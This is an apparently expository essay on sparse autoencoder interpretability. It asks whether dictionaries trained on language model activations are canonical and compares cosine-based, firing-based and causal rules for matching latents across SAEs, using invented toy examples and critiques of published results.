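# Measuring whether sparse dictionaries are canonical by matching and stitching their latents

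## What a sparse dictionary is and what would make it canonical

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. At any point inside the language model, each token (a word or a piece of one) produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. The SAE rebuilds that vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned list, its dictionary. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can read. That work has to start from some set of parts, and some researchers hoped that dictionary entries would be the model's own basic units, not just one convenient description of it. If they are, a second dictionary trained on the same model should contain them too, and researchers can measure whether it does.

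### Why single neurons are poor units

The first candidate for a basic unit was the single neuron, one coordinate of the activation vector. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer (a minimal version of the architecture behind current language models) with 512 neurons, and found one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the vision model Inception v1, a single neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

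The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if it gives each feature its own direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of neurons. The directions overlap a little, but this does limited harm when only a few features are present at once. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a direction for Arabic script that had coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons. The neuron that tracked this direction best responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone looking only at individual neurons would have missed the Arabic feature.

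Polysemanticity can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one neuron that either fires or doesn't, and data with four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts the token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for A or B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The model does better when its neuron responds to two features, which is a reason to doubt that sparser architectures alone would produce neurons that each respond to one.

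*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defends neurons as a unit of analysis, arguing that recent work on circuits (the chains of parts that carry out a computation) skipped them as a baseline, so nobody knows how much SAEs add. But it also says the field still needs principled ways to cluster neurons, which suggests that one neuron is often too small a unit.

### How an SAE builds a dictionary

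An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, lightly adapted:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, of length $n$, and $f(x)$ is its code, of length $m$, with nearly all entries zero. The function $\sigma$ keeps the code sparse and non-negative. Column $i$ of the decoder matrix, $d_i$, is the direction that entry $i$ adds when it is nonzero. The width $m$ is usually far larger than $n$. Bricken and colleagues used up to 131,072 entries for 512 neurons, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million entries on GPT-4 activations (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024).

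Training minimises a loss with two main parts, a reconstruction error and a penalty $S$ on codes that are not sparse:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

A toy case with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Take activations with two coordinates and a dictionary of three unit directions, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, with no bias. Let $x = (1.3, 1.6)$, and let the penalty be the sum of the activations. Two possible codes for this input are:

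| Code | Reconstruction | Squared error | Sum of activations | Loss at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.3, 1.6, 0) | (1.3, 1.6) | 0 | 2.90 | 0.290 |
| (0, 0, 2.06) | (1.236, 1.648) | 0.0064 | 2.06 | 0.212 |

The first code is exact but uses two active entries. The second is slightly wrong but uses only one, and it has the lower loss. When λ is below about 0.0076, the first code has the lower loss instead. So even with a fixed dictionary, the preferred description of an input depends on the researcher's choice of λ.

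SAE variants differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The ReLU version sets negative values to zero and adds an L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the activations, so training pushes an entry to zero when it reduces the reconstruction error by less than it adds to the penalty. The TopK version drops the penalty and keeps the $k$ largest values for each input. With $k = 1$ and encoder weights equal to the decoder directions, the toy encoder gives the three entries values of 1.3, 1.6 and 2.06 and keeps only the last. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced BatchTopK in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. It keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ inputs, so a complicated input can use more entries than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each entry. Gao and colleagues favour TopK partly because the L1 penalty also shrinks activations that should stay large,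 and partly because TopK directly fixes L0, the average number of active entries.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish what the SAE learns from what the model represents. They use *latent* for a learned pair, the activation $f_i$ and the direction $d_i$, and *feature* for a property of the model's representations or behaviour that a latent may capture. Much of the literature, including Bricken and colleagues, uses "feature" for both, which assumes without testing that the latents capture properties of the model.

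### Unique, complete and atomic

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A set is unique if there are no alternative versions of it, complete if it includes every feature needed to explain the network, and atomic if none of its units can be divided into smaller ones. Testing each property requires a different comparison.

For uniqueness, researchers train the same SAE again on the same data with a different seed, the number that fixes its random start, and check whether the same dictionary comes back. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, turn this into a definition. Two independently trained SAEs, with encoders $f$ and $f'$ and decoder matrices $D$ and $D'$, agree if some reordering $\Pi$ of the latents gives

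$$\|f(x) - \Pi f'(x)\| \le \epsilon_z \quad \text{and} \quad \|D - D'\Pi^{\top}\| \le \epsilon_D$$

for small tolerances and almost every input. ($\Pi$ may also flip signs, because one of their designs permits negative activations.) The condition on codes does not follow from the condition on directions. The toy example had one dictionary and two codes, and Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries the ambiguity is unavoidable: whatever continuous sparse encoder one picks, another reconstructs just as accurately and fires different latents on some inputs.

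They also point out that agreement between runs is necessary for recovering any true set of features. It is not sufficient, because a training method with a consistent bias would return the same wrong dictionary every time. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) casts doubt on whether runs agree in practice.

Testing completeness requires comparing dictionaries of different widths. If a wider SAE has latents that carry information missing from a narrower one, the narrower one is incomplete. Leask and colleagues check this by stitching: they move latents from one SAE into another and measure the change in reconstruction. Stitching can show that a dictionary is incomplete but can't prove that it is complete, because an SAE of a width nobody has trained might still reveal missing information.

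To test atomicity, we check whether a latent's direction can be decomposed into a sparse sum of other meaningful directions. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one per colour and one per shape, and use two of them for every coloured shape. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one per combination, and use only one each time. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, even though "blue square" is not a basic unit. The toy dictionary above had the same defect, since $d_3$ is $0.6\,d_1 + 0.8\,d_2$. Widening a dictionary to make it more complete may therefore make it less atomic.

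### The conjecture of an idealised set

The best-known statement of the hope for canonical units came in 2023, when Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is some idealised set of features that dictionary learning would return with an unlimited dictionary size. They suggested that the true features form clusters with similar directions, and that a dictionary too small to hold them all returns less specific latents that represent roughly the same features. If so, the exact dictionary size hardly matters, and a small dictionary is a fair summary of a large one. They took no position on whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features.

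The conjecture was prompted by feature splitting, in which several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent from a smaller one. The researchers' main example is base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. At width 512, the dictionary had one base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every base64 token. At width 4,096, it had three, which together covered roughly the same tokens. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third fired on base64 strings that decode to ordinary ASCII text, a pattern the researchers didn't see at first. At width 16,384, there were many more base64 latents.

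The split between letters and digits makes sense because the tokeniser would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token. A lone digit therefore implies that a non-digit comes next, and the digit latent gives less weight to digits as the next token. This fits the conjecture well, though it is one hand-picked case. When Bricken and colleagues traced latents for mathematics and physics text across widths, they found that latents merged as well as split, so the structure was more complex than a tree. Merging is harder to reconcile with the idea that small dictionaries merely summarise large ones.

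*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a more troublesome effect called feature absorption. When a specific feature never occurs without a general one, the SAE can use one fewer active latent by building the general feature's direction into the specific latent and leaving the general latent inactive. In an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B, a latent for "starts with S" fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word supplies the "starts with S" direction instead.

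The conjecture also has a problem if "unlimited" is taken literally. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading its latents densely over the whole space, but its dictionary would have no structure. So the conjecture needs a condition on sparsity as well as width. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) demonstrates this on a small scale, using networks of 64 hidden neurons on a parity task that limits the number of meaningful features. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 or somewhat more, the number of features the SAEs found levelled off as the dictionary grew to 16 times the size of the hidden layer. At 0.01 the number kept rising, and at 10 the penalty eliminated the features.

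Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make this idea more precise. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ out of $M$ well-separated directions, in sufficiently varied combinations. Any dictionary with the same $M$ and $K$ that meets the same conditions and reproduces the activations exactly is then the same dictionary, up to the order of its entries. A smaller dictionary can reproduce them exactly only if it sometimes uses at least $2K$ entries for a single activation. They also derive that, at a suitable sparsity, larger imperfect dictionaries should recover more of the true features, starting with the most common. On two text-embedding models, about 70% of the latents in their SAEs of width 4,096 had a match in every one of five larger SAEs, up to width 131,072. This is considerably more persistence than discussions of splitting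 would suggest, but close to a third of the latents had no match in at least one larger SAE.

### Why latents need matching

To speak of a "match" at all, one needs a way to decide that latent 17 of one dictionary corresponds to latent 2,305 of another. The index numbers are no help. The reconstruction is a sum, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) spells out the algebra. In the notation used here, if a permutation matrix $P$ shuffles the encoder's outputs and its inverse shuffles the decoder's columns to suit, then

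$$\hat{x}' = (W_{dec}P^{-1})\,\sigma(P\,W_{enc}\,x + P\,b_{enc}) + b_{dec} = \hat{x}$$

for every input. The toy dictionary has 3! = 6 equivalent orderings, and a dictionary of width 4,096 has 4,096!. Training has no reason to prefer one over another, so the random start settles it. As Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, observe, two runs could learn the same dictionary under different indices, and a comparison of latent 1 with latent 1 would miss it completely.

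Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, address this problem during training by imposing a strict order on the SAE's latents. With ordinary SAEs, researchers have to pair the latents after training. A second ambiguity, in scale, is easier to remove. In a ReLU SAE, doubling a latent's activation and halving its decoder vector leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so researchers usually rescale every decoder vector to length 1 before comparing latents.

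The method for pairing latents depends on whether both dictionaries come from the same model. If they come from the same place in one model, their decoder directions lie in the same space. The cosine between two directions then measures how similar they are, and Leask and colleagues can move latents between SAEs without transforming them first.

Cosine similarity doesn't work for matching latents between models. Pythia-70m has activation vectors of 512 numbers at each layer and Pythia-160m has 768, so the cosine between their latents isn't defined. Even with equal dimensions, the cosine would be unreliable because each model learns its own coordinates. Suppose a second model had the toy dictionary rotated by 90 degrees. Its first latent would point along (0, 1), giving a cosine of 0 with its true counterpart and 1 with the wrong latent, $d_2$.

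Comparisons between models therefore need descriptions that don't depend on either model's coordinates. Bricken and colleagues compared latents by their activations on a shared set of tokens and by their effects on the predicted next token. In a second transformer that differed only in its seed and in the tokens used to train its SAE, they found a counterpart to the Arabic-script latent whose activations correlated with the original's at 0.91. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) pair latents by correlated activations, then use measures that ignore rotation to test whether the paired directions have the same arrangement in both models. A poor score could mean that the models represent different features, or that the two SAEs divided the same features differently, as SAEs trained on a single model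 already do. Distinguishing these explanations requires a baseline that compares SAEs trained on the same model.

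## Comparing the directions of latents

For two SAEs trained at the same place in the same model, the usual comparison starts from the cosine between decoder directions. For latent $i$ of one dictionary and latent $j$ of the other, this is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d'_j\|}$$

The cosine is 1 if the two directions coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The lengths cancel, so the vectors don't need rescaling first. Two dictionaries of width 16,384 give about 268 million cosines. To judge whether the dictionaries agree, researchers need a rule for pairing latents and a score for the pairs, and the answer can depend on both.

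### Why decoder directions

Each latent also has an encoder direction, its row of $W_{enc}$, which could be compared instead. Leask and colleagues use decoder directions because they capture what a latent does to the reconstruction, and because decoder cosines take less compute than comparing activations. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) gives a similar reason, that decoder matching doesn't require running any data through the model. As a check, the paper also matches latents by their average activation on each of 50,000 images. Both kinds of matching rank the training methods in the same order, though this doesn't show that they pair the same latents.

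The main problem with encoder directions is that they depend on a latent's neighbours. The decoder direction represents a latent's contribution, but the encoder has to detect that contribution among others that overlap with it. Suppose a model uses the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and a latent must measure how much of (1, 0) is present. An encoder pointing along (1, 0) would also respond to the other direction, at 0.6 times its strength. The encoder (1, −0.75) avoids this, since its dot product is 1 with (1, 0) and 0 with (0.6, 0.8), but its cosine similarity with the latent's decoder direction, (1, 0), is only 0.8.

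If a second SAE has the same latent but the neighbour points along (0.6, −0.8), the encoder that avoids interference is (1, 0.75). The decoder cosine between the two latents is 1, but the encoder cosine is 0.28. Someone comparing encoders would report a mismatch even though only the neighbour differs.

Trained SAEs show the same pattern. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a mean cosine similarity of 0.57 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions, and the similarity tended to be lower for latents with close neighbours. The gap varies a lot between SAEs. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports a mean of about 0.8 for SAEs on Gemma-2-9B, dropping to about 0.55 in early layers. The mean for SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B was well below these values.

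*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a LessWrong post on SAEs for GPT-2 small, found more matches when comparing decoder directions than when comparing encoder directions. Its author suggests that this is because the L1 penalty restricts the encoder. But most of the post's SAEs were TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty, so interference between latents seems the better explanation.

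Decoder cosine ignores the encoder, which determines whether a latent fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how a TopK SAE can learn the right decoder direction for a latent whose encoder value is almost never among the $k$ largest, so the dictionary contains the direction but rarely uses it. Some researchers therefore require both the encoders and the decoders to match. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared only if the encoder and decoder matchings pair it with the same counterpart and both cosines are high enough. When the two matchings disagreed, both cosines were usually low.

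### Four ways to pair latents

The rules are easiest to compare on a small example. Here are invented cosines between dictionary A, with latents A1 to A3, and dictionary B, with latents B1 to B3:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

A1 and A2 have the same nearest neighbour, B1. The rules differ in what they do about this.

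**Maximum cosine.** Each latent is matched to the latent in the other dictionary with which it has the highest cosine, $\max_j s_{ij}$, even if another latent has the same match. From A to B, this gives A1–B1 (0.90), A2–B1 (0.85) and A3–B3 (0.75), leaving out B2. From B to A, it gives B1–A1 (0.90), B2–A1 (0.65) and B3–A3 (0.75), leaving out A2. The rule allows many-to-one pairs and is asymmetric, so the direction needs to be reported with each result.

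**Mutual nearest neighbour** matching pairs two latents only if each is the other's nearest neighbour. A1 pairs with B1, and A3 pairs with B3. A2's nearest neighbour is B1, but B1 is closer to A1, so A2 has no partner. B2 has no partner either.

**Greedy pairing** matches the two latents with the highest cosine in the table, removes them and repeats. Here it pairs A1 with B1 (0.90), then A3 with B3 (0.75) and finally A2 with B2 (0.30). A2 and B2 are paired only because no other latents are left.

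The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine. It selects A1–B2 (0.65), A2–B1 (0.85) and A3–B3 (0.75), for a total of 2.25, compared with 1.95 for the greedy pairing. It splits A1 and B1, the closest pair in the table, because moving A1 from B1 to B2 lowers the total by 0.25, while moving A2 from B2 to B1 raises it by 0.55.

### Scores for a whole dictionary

There are two common ways to summarise the result. One is to average the cosines of the pairs, and the other is to report the share of latents whose pair reaches some threshold. With maximum cosine, the average is

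$$\text{mean maximum cosine}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j s_{ij}$$

For one-to-one matching, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries of width $m$, it is

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|s_{i\,\pi(i)}\right|$$

where $\pi$ ranges over every way of assigning each latent in one dictionary its own partner in the other. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best $\pi$ without trying all $m!$ of them. Song and colleagues took the score from independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals, in which the sign of a component is arbitrary. That explains the absolute value. But a latent with non-negative activations can't make up for a reversed decoder direction, so PW-MCC would give a perfect score to a pair of latents that push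 the activation in opposite ways.

The example gives the following scores:

| Rule | Mean cosine of pairs | Latents matched at 0.7 | Latents matched at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum cosine, A to B | 0.83 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Maximum cosine, B to A | 0.77 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | 0.83 (two pairs) | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Greedy pairing | 0.65 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Hungarian matching (PW-MCC) | 0.75 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

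So the same cosines can give anything from two thirds to complete agreement, depending on the matching rule. Some of this ordering of the rules holds in general. A latent's partner under a one-to-one rule can't be closer than its nearest neighbour, so with the same treatment of signs, PW-MCC can't exceed the mean maximum cosine in either direction. Ties aside, greedy pairing also keeps every mutual pair, because neither latent has a higher cosine with another latent and so neither can be paired elsewhere first. At any threshold, then, maximum cosine matches at least as large a share of latents as greedy pairing, which matches at least as large a share as mutual nearest neighbours.

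Two matching rules can also match the same share of latents but disagree about which ones. At a threshold of 0.7, the greedy and Hungarian rules both match two of A's three latents, but the greedy rule rejects A2 and the Hungarian rule rejects A1, which has the highest cosine in the table. This doesn't matter much for a headline percentage, but it does for someone who wants a list of the latents that two dictionaries share.

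An average also loses information. A PW-MCC of 0.75 could mean that every latent has a partner with similarity 0.75, or that half have an exact partner and the rest have one at 0.5. Reporting the share of latents above a similarity threshold can distinguish these cases, but then one has to justify the choice of threshold.

### A partner is not yet a match

Hungarian matching gives every latent a partner, including latents that have no real counterpart. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, show how far apart pairing and matching can be. They compared SAEs trained on smaller amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, running the Hungarian algorithm separately on encoders and decoders. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

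| Training tokens | Both matchings select the same partner | Same partner, and both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

At 5 million tokens, the mean decoder cosine of the pairs was 0.454, so most latents had an identifiable partner that pointed in a noticeably different direction. In one example from a ReLU SAE, with an average alignment between 0.4 and 0.6, a latent for medical terms was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code.

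The agreement between encoder and decoder matchings may partly come from shared initial weights, though Ghosh and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the smaller runs were already learning recognisable counterparts. In two of their three example pairs, the latent has the same index number in both SAEs (2782 with 2782, and 1507 with 1507). With at least 16,384 latents to choose from, that would be a remarkable coincidence unless the two runs started from the same weights. If they did, both matchings could reflect the shared start, and part of the 66.6% would be weak evidence of what the SAEs learned.

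### How much the rule changes in practice

For dictionaries of equal width, the choice between Hungarian and nearest-neighbour matching seems to matter less than the toy example suggests. Paulo and Belrose found that most latents had the same cosine under both methods. The LessWrong post uses maximum cosine and includes the caveat that skipping the Hungarian algorithm may have inflated the match rates. Given Paulo and Belrose's result, I expect any inflation to be small when the widths are equal.

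In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained TopK SAEs on three small language models before and after pruning, and measured how many latents of the original model's SAE reappeared in the pruned model's SAE. Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero to reduce the resources needed to run it. They tested magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, and Wanda, which also takes into account how large the inputs to each weight tend to be. They applied three of the matching rules to the same SAEs (maximum cosine, mutual nearest neighbours and greedy pairing), each at thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1.

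The match rates in the paper are for mutual nearest neighbours at 0.7, which the researchers chose as the most conservative rule. For Gemma 3 1B they include:

| Weights removed | Magnitude pruning | Wanda |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73.2% | 83.9% |
| 30% | 52.1% | 66.9% |
| 60% | 1.2% | 17.3% |

Greedy pairing and maximum cosine can't give lower rates than these at the same threshold, but the paper doesn't report how much higher their rates were. Its results therefore support the ranking of the two pruning methods under one strict matching rule, but don't show how much the rates depend on that rule.

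A larger problem is that the baseline compares SAEs trained with different seeds, while the SAEs compared across pruning levels probably started from the same weights, since the paper uses seed 0 as the reference for those comparisons. When the researchers trained two SAEs on the same unpruned Gemma 3 model with different seeds, only 2.7% of latents matched. Across all models and conditions, the rate between seeds was 1.1% to 3.9%. After light pruning, 50% to 80% of latents survived, 18 to 29 times the average between seeds. The shared starting weights are the likely reason for this gap, because a pruned model can't resemble the original more closely than the original resembles itself. The researchers instead argue that the gap must reflect real effects of pruning. Paulo and Belrose raise the same concern about earlier work that matched latents between layers using Gemma Scope, Google's public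 collection of SAEs, which were all trained from one seed.

A shared start could also explain the paper's most surprising finding, that rarely firing latents survive pruning best. After 30% magnitude pruning of Gemma 3, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of latents survived, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning preserves specialised information. But a latent that seldom fires also receives few training updates, so it may stay close to its initial direction, which would be the same in both SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found roughly the opposite between SAEs with different seeds, where the rarest latents were the ones that other runs failed to reproduce. Using different seeds for the SAEs of the original and pruned models would help separate these explanations.

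The very low rates between seeds may be due more to the small amount of training data than to the strict rule. Each SAE was trained on activations from only 1.5 million tokens, reused about 27 to 55 times in the longer training runs. Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest that with so little data, most latents remain far from where they would end up with longer training.

Borobia and colleagues also tested whether latents with a high cosine matter more to the model. They removed single latents from the 100 best-matched and the 100 worst-matched, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. On the unpruned Gemma 3, the average change was 0.695 for the best-matched and 0.696 for the worst-matched. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the procedure replaces the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which left about 37% of the variance unexplained. If the change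 was measured against the untouched model, that error alone could account for nearly all of both numbers.

### Different widths and split latents

The pairing rule matters much more when the dictionaries have different widths. For GPT-2 small, *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* reports that 89.22% of the latents in an SAE of width 3,072 had a match in one of width 12,288, while 25.56% of the wide SAE's latents had a match in the narrow one. These rates correspond to about 2,741 latents in the narrow SAE and 3,141 in the wide one, so at least 400 of the wide SAE's matched latents must share a counterpart with another latent.

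One-to-one matching can't represent this sharing. When two sets differ in size, the standard approach gives every member of the smaller set exactly one partner and every member of the larger set at most one. *On the Relation Between Autoencoders and Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2024) sets out this approach for comparing patterns of DNA mutations. With widths of 3,072 and 12,288, at least 9,216 latents in the wide SAE get no partner, however similar they are to latents in the narrow one. Song and colleagues define their general score in the same way and divide by the smaller width. A score of 1 would then mean that the wide dictionary contains the narrow one, but it wouldn't measure the other three quarters of the wide dictionary's latents.

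Splitting causes the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose the three latents that replaced Bricken and colleagues' base64 latent, for letters, digits and encoded text, had cosines of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.72 to the original. One-to-one matching pairs the original with the letters latent. The other two are also related to the original, but they end up with no partner or an unrelated one, and a researcher could mistake them for new discoveries. Maximum cosine links all three to the original. However, it would give a similar result if the wide dictionary contained three near-copies of one latent, which would waste capacity without giving a finer description. Neither rule distinguishes splitting from duplication, although checking the cosines among the three latents themselves would help.

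Leask and colleagues link any two latents whose decoder cosine exceeds a threshold and treat each connected group as a unit, so latents don't have to be matched in pairs. In the toy table, a threshold of 0.6 links A1 to B1 and B2, and A2 to B1, so these four latents form one group while A3 and B3 form another. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the link between A1 and B2, which leaves B2 on its own. Groups can represent splitting and merging together, but they depend on the threshold, and a single link is enough to join two otherwise separate groups.

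A latent can also be matched to several counterparts, with its weight split among them. Suvorikova and colleagues set each latent's weight to its share of the dictionary's total squared activation, then find the way to move one dictionary's weights onto the other's that gives the smallest total penalty. With decoder cosines, the penalty for moving a unit of weight from latent $i$ to latent $j$ is $2 - 2s_{ij}$. They also add a term that makes the solution unique and spreads the weight slightly more evenly.

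Suppose A1 and B1 in the toy table have weights of 0.5, every other latent has a weight of 0.25, and there is no spreading term. The optimal plan then sends half of A1's weight to B1 and half to B2, all of A2's weight to B1, and all of A3's to B3. It keeps the close link between A1 and B1, which Hungarian matching had to break, and still accounts for A2 and B2. If all six latents had equal weights, the optimal plan would be the Hungarian matching.

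Suvorikova and colleagues prove that when a latent splits cleanly into parts that fire on separate inputs, each part receives its share of the original's squared activation. The proof covers only that latent and its parts. In a full dictionary, other latents compete for the same weight, so a division of 50%, 30% and 20% doesn't by itself show that a latent has split three ways.

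## Comparing when latents fire and what they do to the output

A latent's decoder direction describes what it adds to the reconstruction, but not when. Two latents can have the same decoder direction but fire on different text, or fire on exactly the same tokens but add unrelated vectors. To detect these differences, researchers compare the latents' activations on a shared set of tokens, or remove each latent in turn and compare how the model's output changes.

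### Scores for firing together

Suppose both SAEs process the same tokens. Write $f_i$ for the activation of latent $i$ in the first SAE and $f'_j$ for that of latent $j$ in the second. The Pearson correlation is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{E[f_i f'_j] - E[f_i]\,E[f'_j]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma'_j}$$

where $E$ is the average over tokens and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Suvorikova and colleagues use a version that doesn't subtract the means, the uncentred co-activation:

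$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{E[f_i f'_j]}{\sqrt{E[f_i^2]\,E[f'^2_j]}}$$

We can measure how similarly two latents fire by taking the cosine between their lists of activations, which have one entry per token. The cosine runs from 0 to 1 because activations are never negative.

The two scores are nearly equal for latents that rarely fire, because their mean activations are close to zero, but differ for latents that fire often. Suppose two latents each fire on a share $p$ of tokens, always at the same strength and independently of each other. Their Pearson correlation is 0, but their co-activation is $p$, or 0.25 if each fires on a quarter of all tokens.

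Bricken and colleagues used a third score, the masked cosine, to trace latents across dictionary widths. They compute the cosine between two latents' activations on only the tokens where the first fires, then on only the tokens where the second fires, and take the larger value. Masking to latent $i$'s tokens removes latent $j$'s activations on other tokens from the denominator of $\rho_{ij}$. The numerator stays the same because the product of the activations is zero on those other tokens. If a share $q$ of latent $j$'s total squared activation falls on tokens where latent $i$ fires, the cosine on those tokens is $\rho_{ij}/\sqrt{q}$. Since $q$ is at most 1, the masked cosine is never lower than the co-activation.

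For example, if one latent fires on 10 of 1,000 tokens and another fires on 5, with 4 tokens in common and every activation at strength 1, their Pearson correlation is 0.56 and their co-activation is 0.57. The cosine is 0.63 on the first latent's tokens and 0.89 on the second's, so the masked cosine, which is the larger of the two, is 0.89. It is high because the broader latent fires on 4 of the narrower one's 5 tokens.

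That makes the masked cosine useful for finding splits, but it also produces false links. If a latent fires on a single token in the sample, its masked cosine with any other latent that fires there is exactly 1. Bricken and colleagues left out latents with extremely low firing rates, which removes the worst cases. But a latent that fires at a steady strength on nearly every token would still score close to 1 with any narrow latent of steady strength. Their graph links two latents when the score exceeds about 0.4, a threshold they picked to make the graph readable, so a link is only a loose sign that the latents are related.

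### Scores for effects on the output

Causal similarity compares what happens when each latent is missing. Let $G(x)$ be the model's output as a function of the activation vector $x$. The output might be the logits, the scores from which a language model computes its next-token probabilities. Removing latent $i$ changes the output by

$$e_i(x) = G(x - f_i(x)\,d_i) - G(x)$$

and the causal similarity of two latents is the cosine between their changes, taken over all inputs together:

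$$s^{\text{causal}}_{ij} = \frac{E[e_i \cdot e'_j]}{\sqrt{E\|e_i\|^2\;E\|e'_j\|^2}}$$

Measuring what latents do to the output requires a fresh run of the model's later layers for each latent. Bricken and colleagues judged that the full calculation would take too much compute, even for a one-layer transformer, and looked for substitutes that take less. In a one-layer transformer, each latent has fixed logit weights, which show how much it raises or lowers each vocabulary token's score. The obvious substitute is the correlation between two latents' logit weights.

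The logit-weight correlations were low, even for latents with similar activations. The two Arabic-script latents with an activation correlation of 0.91 had a logit-weight correlation of only 0.23. Another pair fired on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, and both latents predicted the full stop that follows. Their activations correlated at 0.98, but their logit weights correlated negatively. The full stop was the only token to which both latents gave a large weight. The weights on all the other tokens looked like noise, and Bricken and colleagues suggest that these weights may not matter because other parts of the model already rule those tokens out. If so, a correlation over the whole vocabulary mostly reflects weights that don't affect the model's predictions.

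Their second substitute multiplies a latent's activation on each token by its logit weight for the actual next token. Two latents score highly if they help or hurt the same predictions. These scores agreed well with activation similarity, and the researchers concluded that activation correlation was a good enough proxy for both in their one-layer models. But some of that agreement arises because both measures include the activation.

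### Directions and firing can disagree completely

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder cosine and co-activation place no limits on each other, even when the SAE reconstructs every activation exactly. Their proof gives one construction for each extreme:

- **Same direction, never active together.** Every activation vector is $z\,g$, for a fixed unit direction $g$ and a varying strength $z$. One latent fires at strength $z$ when $z \le 2$, and another fires at strength $z$ when $z > 2$. Both have decoder direction $g$. The decoder cosine is 1 and the co-activation is 0.
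- **Always active together, perpendicular directions.** Every activation vector is $z\,(g_1 + g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are perpendicular. Two latents fire at strength $z$ on every input, and one adds $z\,g_1$ while the other adds $z\,g_2$. The decoder cosine is 0 and the co-activation is 1.

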